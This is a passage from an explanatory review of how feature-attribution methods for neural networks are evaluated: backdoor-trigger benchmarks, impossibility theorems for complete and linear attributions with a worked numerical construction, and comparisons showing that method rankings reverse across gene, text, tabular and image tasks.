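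*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers randomized controls a minimal test, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. In the running example, scores of 8 and 12 account for the full output of 20, but so do scores of 11 and 9, and more data would not show that one pair is correct. The paper proposes stating in advance which questions an explanation should answer, such as what would happen after a particular change, and measuring how well it answers them.

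### Planted triggers and hand-built models

Another way to test scores is to use a model whose mechanism is already known. Yang and colleagues create such a mechanism with a backdoor, a technique attackers use to control a model's predictions. They add a trigger pattern to some training images, relabel those images and train the model on the resulting dataset. The trigger then determines the prediction whenever it appears.

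One way to evaluate a method is to explain the prediction for an image with a trigger, then replace the highest-scoring pixels with those from the clean original. If the highest-scoring pixels cover the trigger, this removes it. Because the replacements come from the same photograph, the result stays much closer to a normal image than it would with gray patches.

Yang and colleagues judge benchmarks by four criteria: whether a benchmark leaves the model unchanged, keeps its inputs similar to the training data, provides a correct answer to check against, and uses a measure that responds when the attribution scores change. They rate their own benchmark at 3.5 out of 4 and the others at 2 to 3. Deletion tests lose points for unusual inputs, and retraining loses points for changing the model. In benchmarks based on computer-generated scenes, the correct answer is supposed to be the area of an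 object, but the object's shadow can also reveal its presence.

Planted triggers have a similar weakness. A model might learn to recognize only one corner of the trigger. A method that highlights only that corner would then be right but might get a lower score. If the model needs every part of the trigger, removing any one part restores the original prediction, so the test can't show whether the method divided the joint effect well among the parts. A trigger is also a much simpler cue than the many features that usually determine a prediction, so a method that works on triggers may not work on ordinary predictions.

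In their benchmark, Yang and colleagues also treat the choice of output to explain as a confounding factor. If a comparison uses logits for one method and probabilities for another, a difference between the outputs can look like a difference between the methods. They use the benchmark to find a common setup for different types of method.

*WOMBAT* (2026) provides models of molecules, and because the models' internal computation is known, researchers can also find out why an attribution method fails. In some examples, the paper traces the errors of integrated gradients to small disturbances that pass from one atom's activations to another's until they reach the output. The resulting gradients add credit that doesn't belong to the intended mechanism.

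### The impossibility theorems

Axioms are the only kind of faithfulness that needs no experiment, but they don't guarantee useful predictions. The theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues use against completeness is about predicting, from a feature's score, how the model responds to small changes in that feature. It covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that, in a model without interactions, each feature's score depends only on its own part of the model. The theorem assumes that the class of models is rich enough, that the feature can vary continuously, and that the baseline (or at least part of it, if it is a distribution) lies outside the range of changes the user asks about.

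A small construction shows how the proof works. Suppose the feature's value is 3, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about values from 2 to 4. Consider three models, each made of straight lines between the values shown:

| Behavior from 2 to 4 | Output at 0 | at 2 | at 3 | at 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Falls | −5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| Stays flat | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

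Completeness requires a score of f(3) − f(0) = 5 for all three models. Each needs only one ReLU; the first, for example, is −5 + 2x − max(0, x − 2). Changing the output at 0 from −5 to 5 and connecting it to the output at 2 with a new straight line would give all three a score of −5, without changing their outputs between 2 and 4. Linearity extends the result to several features, since adding separate functions of other features leaves this feature's score unchanged.

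A user who sees a score of 5 must apply the same rule to the rising model and the falling one. If the rule answers "rising" with probability q, it is right with probability q for the first and 1 − q for the second. The two probabilities sum to 1, as they would if the user ignored the score and guessed. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a higher sum.

Gradients do distinguish the three models, with slopes of 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes to that feature are small enough. For larger changes, gradients can fail too, because the function's slope may change within the range.

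The most direct reply is to move the baseline closer. With a baseline of 2.9, the three scores become 0.1, −0.1 and 0, which all have the correct sign. The theorem no longer applies, because the baseline lies inside the range the user asks about. But the scores explain only the change from 2.9 to 3, and they are little more than gradients multiplied by 0.1.

The theorem also doesn't cover units that are only present or absent, such as words. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete features only if those features have more than a few possible values. In a model without interactions, a complete and linear score for a word equals the effect of removing it. With interactions, the score depends on how the method divides joint effects, so it can still predict the effect of removal poorly.

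Defenders can also reply that trained networks are not chosen to be misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a family of models, a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of these models. For n = 2 and a baseline of 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the signs differ in about 31% of models. However, the proof leaves out the baseline's average, so it holds only if that average is zero. With a fixed baseline of 0.8, which also meets the stated conditions, the signs differ in only about 2% of models.

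Their experiments on trained networks are stronger evidence, because Shapley values and integrated gradients came close to random guessing there too. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set each feature to its minimum value, but users couldn't have known this in advance.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the effect of changes directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a model that reacts to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, without any false alarms. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach is better for testing a specific suspicion than for a general search.

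*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable across models and complete. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. Suppose two equally good models use correlated features A and B, but one relies more on A and the other more on B. A faithful ranking must put A first for one model and B first for the other, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. The four-line proof has been checked in the proof language Lean.

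This may partly explain why Grundy's marker genes changed from one network to another, since many genes are active together. An analyst can give up stability and explain one model, or report that A and B are tied. Averaging scores over many models makes the ranking more stable, but the ranking then no longer describes any single model.

### Where the rankings reverse

No method leads on all of these tests, and plain gradients change places most dramatically:

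| Test | Best results | Near random or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing ten genes per tumor type | Integrated gradients, gradient×input | Plain gradients |
| Rewriting movie reviews | Size of the gradient, then ablation | Integrated gradients, KernelSHAP |
| Predicting small changes in tabular data | Gradients and other local methods, on some datasets | Integrated gradients, Shapley values |

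The kind of input probably explains part of the reversal. Gene activity varies enormously, and a gene with a large gradient may be so inactive that replacing its value barely changes the output. Multiplying the gradient by the distance from the baseline corrects for this. For a word, that distance is measured from an embedding of zeros, which has no particular meaning, so the multiplication may add more noise than information. The third test is about the effects of small changes, which is what gradients measure.

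Rankings also change between models on the same kind of data. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masked genes in order of their scores and found that LRP was the most faithful method for every model tested. Integrated gradients scored higher than gradient×input in two of three comparisons (1.160 against −0.600, and 0.068 against −0.121) but lower in the third (−1.576 against 0.268). LRP's lead agrees with Achtibat and colleagues' results for Llama 2.

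The same attribution method can give different results depending on how the model was trained. Arrighi and colleagues trained image classifiers either in the usual way or with contrastive learning, which places images of the same class close together in the model's internal representation. Grad-CAM maps were generally more faithful for the contrastive models, and they changed less when the image was slightly altered. But they also changed less when the target class was changed, which makes them less useful for explaining why the model chose one class over another.
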